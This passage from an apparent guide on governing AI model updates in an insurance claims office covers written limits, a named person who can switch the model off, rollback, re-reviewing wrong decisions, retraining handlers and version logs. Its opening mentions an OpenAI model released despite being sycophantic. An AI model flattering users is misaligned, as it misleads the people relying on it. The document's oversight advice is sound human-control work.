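An insurer that none of these rules covers can still borrow the idea behind the FDA's plans, which is to agree on the tests and their consequences before the change. OpenAI's staff weighed good figures against testers' unease when the sycophantic model was ready to go out, and decided wrongly. Limits in writing make that kind of decision harder to bend. The claims office might agree on these:

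| Check | Limit | Action if the result is beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips in any type of claim | 5% | Don't use the new version for that type |
| CUSUM chart of weekly refusals | 4 points | Run both versions on the same claims within two days |
| Wrong live decisions in the calibration review | 5% | Return to the old version |
| Seeded errors caught | At least 40% | Have a second person check the kinds of claim that handlers miss |
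| Rise in blind errors typical of the new version, minus the rise on comparison claims | 5 points | Give handlers feedback and check their decisions on those claims |

The numbers are illustrative, and each office has to base its own on the harm a wrong decision causes. In the flip table, negative flips made up 1% of vehicle claims, 2.8% of water claims and 11.3% of theft claims, so the new version would fail only on theft claims.

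The office also needs to decide how to treat sampling error. Suppose a calibration review finds 49 wrong decisions in 811 claims, or 6.0%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The estimate is above the 5% limit, but the true rate could be below it. If the office acts whenever the estimate exceeds 5%, it will act about 89% of the time when the true rate is 6% and about 8% of the time when the true rate is 4%. Those odds are acceptable for returning to the old version, because that step is quick and easy to undo. The office may reasonably want stronger evidence before reopening thousands of decisions.

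### A named person who can stop the model

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many cases and changes the system, the task or the way people work. Handlers can provide only real-time oversight, because no handler sees enough claims to know that wrongful theft refusals have risen across the office.

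The office should therefore name one person who receives the results of every check and can switch off the new version without asking the team that released it. This person needs a deputy and access to the raw figures, and should not have a bonus that depends on the release. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Rehearsing the switch-off before the release will show whether it works and how long it takes.

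Bank examiners already ask banks whether they have "kill switches" and what they would do in case of a failure, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

### Returning to the old version or narrowing the use

If the office doesn't know why a check failed, the safest choice is to switch all claims back to the old version. The office should restore the old instructions, threshold and software along with the model. Switching back is also a model update, so the office should run the reference set on the restored system before handlers use it.

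If the new version's errors are concentrated in one type of claim, it may work better to use that version only for the other types. In the flip table, the old version made 80 errors in 1,000 claims and the new one made 60. If the office kept the old version for theft and used the new one for everything else, it would avoid the new version's 17 negative flips on theft but lose its three corrections there, leaving 46 errors. The real gain may be smaller because the office chose theft after seeing the results, so it should check the combination on fresh claims. Handlers can still learn where each version fails, because the split follows the type of claim.

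If the old version is no longer available, the office can withhold recommendations on theft claims and let handlers decide alone. With 10,000 claims a month, this affects 1,500 and, at four extra minutes each, would add 100 hours of work.

Before switching anything off, the office should save the failed version's outputs, instructions and logs. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) similarly advises banks to evaluate whether they can suspend an AI system, preserve its prompts and activity records, reverse its actions and carry on by other means.

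### Re-reviewing earlier decisions

When a check fails, the office should re-review decisions back to the most recent check that both the model and the handlers passed, because repairing the model doesn't help claimants who have already received a wrong decision. Suppose that check was on 1 March, the update came on 15 March and the next check failed on 1 June. The re-review should start with decisions from 1 March rather than 15 March, because the update may not have caused the failure and the handlers may have drifted before it.

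Reading all 30,000 claims would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The office can narrow the search by running the old version on the stored files for the roughly 25,000 claims decided after the update. At the rates in the flip table, the two versions would disagree on 2,000 of these claims, and the new version alone would be wrong on 750. If handlers caught half of those errors, 375 wrong decisions reached claimants. Judging all 2,000 claims would take about 670 hours. The 500 disagreements about theft would take only about 170 hours and contain 425 of the 750 errors, so the office should start with those.

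This search misses errors that both versions make, correct recommendations that handlers wrongly overturned, and any wrong decisions from the two weeks before the update. A random sample of the other 28,000 claims will show how common these are. If blind reviews suggest that handlers have adopted the error about late reports, the office should also recheck every late-report refusal, whatever the model recommended. It should choose the judges for these files as it does for a calibration review.

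Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework describes similar steps for a bank after an AI "misfire". The bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that it has finished putting things right. For the claims office, this means reopening wrongful refusals without waiting for an appeal. The office should start with people who can't afford repairs or whose deadline for legal action is close. It should also remove the wrong decisions from any future training data, so that the next version doesn't learn to repeat them.

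### Restoring the reviewers

Returning to the old version immediately stops handlers from deferring to the new version's errors, but they keep whatever they have learned from it. In the earlier example, the new version is wrong and the old version right on 300 claims a month. At the error rates measured there, handlers would get 150 of these wrong if shown the bad advice, 57 if the office switched the advice off, and 30 if they judged as they did before the update. Most of the 27 extra errors with the advice off are ones handlers adopted from the new version.

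If the office restores the old version and it recommends the right answer on these claims, handlers will probably make fewer than 57 errors. But some may override its correct recommendations, and others may trust it on claims where only the new version was reliable. The office should therefore repeat the blind review and the seeded errors after the switch. Until the handlers pass both, a second person should check their decisions on the claims concerned.

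Evidence on how to correct drift in reviewers is thin, because nobody has tested a remedy after a real model update. Feedback on individual cases has the best indirect support. Participants in the game by Bansal and colleagues learned the outcome of every decision, and their performance eventually stabilised after an incompatible update. In the experiment by Epping and colleagues, the mix of feedback images changed how readily people reported cancerous cells. A claims office could show each handler the closed claims she got wrong, with the settled answer and the reason for it. It should also include claims she got right, so that she doesn't become suspicious of every recommendation, and leave out the claims it uses for measurement.

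General training looks less promising. In the trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice still misled the physicians trained in AI literacy. Warnings about AI errors seem to help, but it is uncertain how much.

Working without the AI for a while may help reviewers maintain their skill, but it doesn't reliably remove an error they have picked up from it. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants made the AI's typical mistake almost as often after its advice stopped as they had while receiving it. The experiment lasted only one session, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from weeks of practice, especially with feedback.

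Asking reviewers to form their own view first isn't a proven remedy either. One group in the heart-sound trial did this before seeing the AI's answer, and its overall performance was no better. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Recording reviewers' answers before they see the advice is still useful for measuring deference, but the office shouldn't count on it to prevent deference.

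Because the evidence is so limited, the office should test its own remedy. It could give feedback to a random half of its handlers in June and the rest in July, then compare the two halves in a blind review at the end of June. If the feedback lowers the error rate from 19% to 10%, about 236 judgements from each half would probably be enough to detect the difference.

### Version records and forced retirement

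All of these steps depend on knowing which system produced each recommendation. For every claim, the log should record:

- the model name and snapshot, the provider's request number and the time;
- the versions of the instructions, threshold and claims software;
- the recommendation, and whether and when the handler saw it;
- the handler, her decision and the date of any later correction.

If a provider admits months later that some of its servers were faulty, the office can use request numbers to find the affected claims. The office should also keep a separate diary of events that can change handlers' behaviour, such as a training course, a new form or a memo about late reports. The EU minimum of six months for keeping system logs is too short for a claims office, because appeals and court rulings can take longer than that to arrive.

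Providers also decide how long the old version stays available. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The claims office could easily need more. Comparing the versions and settling the disputed answers might take three weeks. A limited release to 5% of claims takes five weeks to reach 600 claims, and five judges working 25 hours a week on the calibration review would need more than four. The total is about 12 weeks, so the old version would be retired before the last check was complete. Raising the limited release to 20% of claims would save nearly four weeks, but it would expose four times as many claimants each week to an unproven version. It would be better to start testing when the new version appears than to wait for the retirement notice.

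Contracts can help with unannounced changes. The *National Law Review* article notes that vendors may modify an underlying model while the customer's contract stays the same, and it suggests terms on material changes, incident reports and audit rights. The claims office could ask its software supplier for 90 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and for access to both versions during that time. The supplier can't promise more than its own model provider allows, so the office should ask what notice the supplier receives.

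The office can't return to the old version once the provider has retired it. Before then, the office should have either a second model that has passed the same checks or enough trained handlers to decide the most serious claims without a model.
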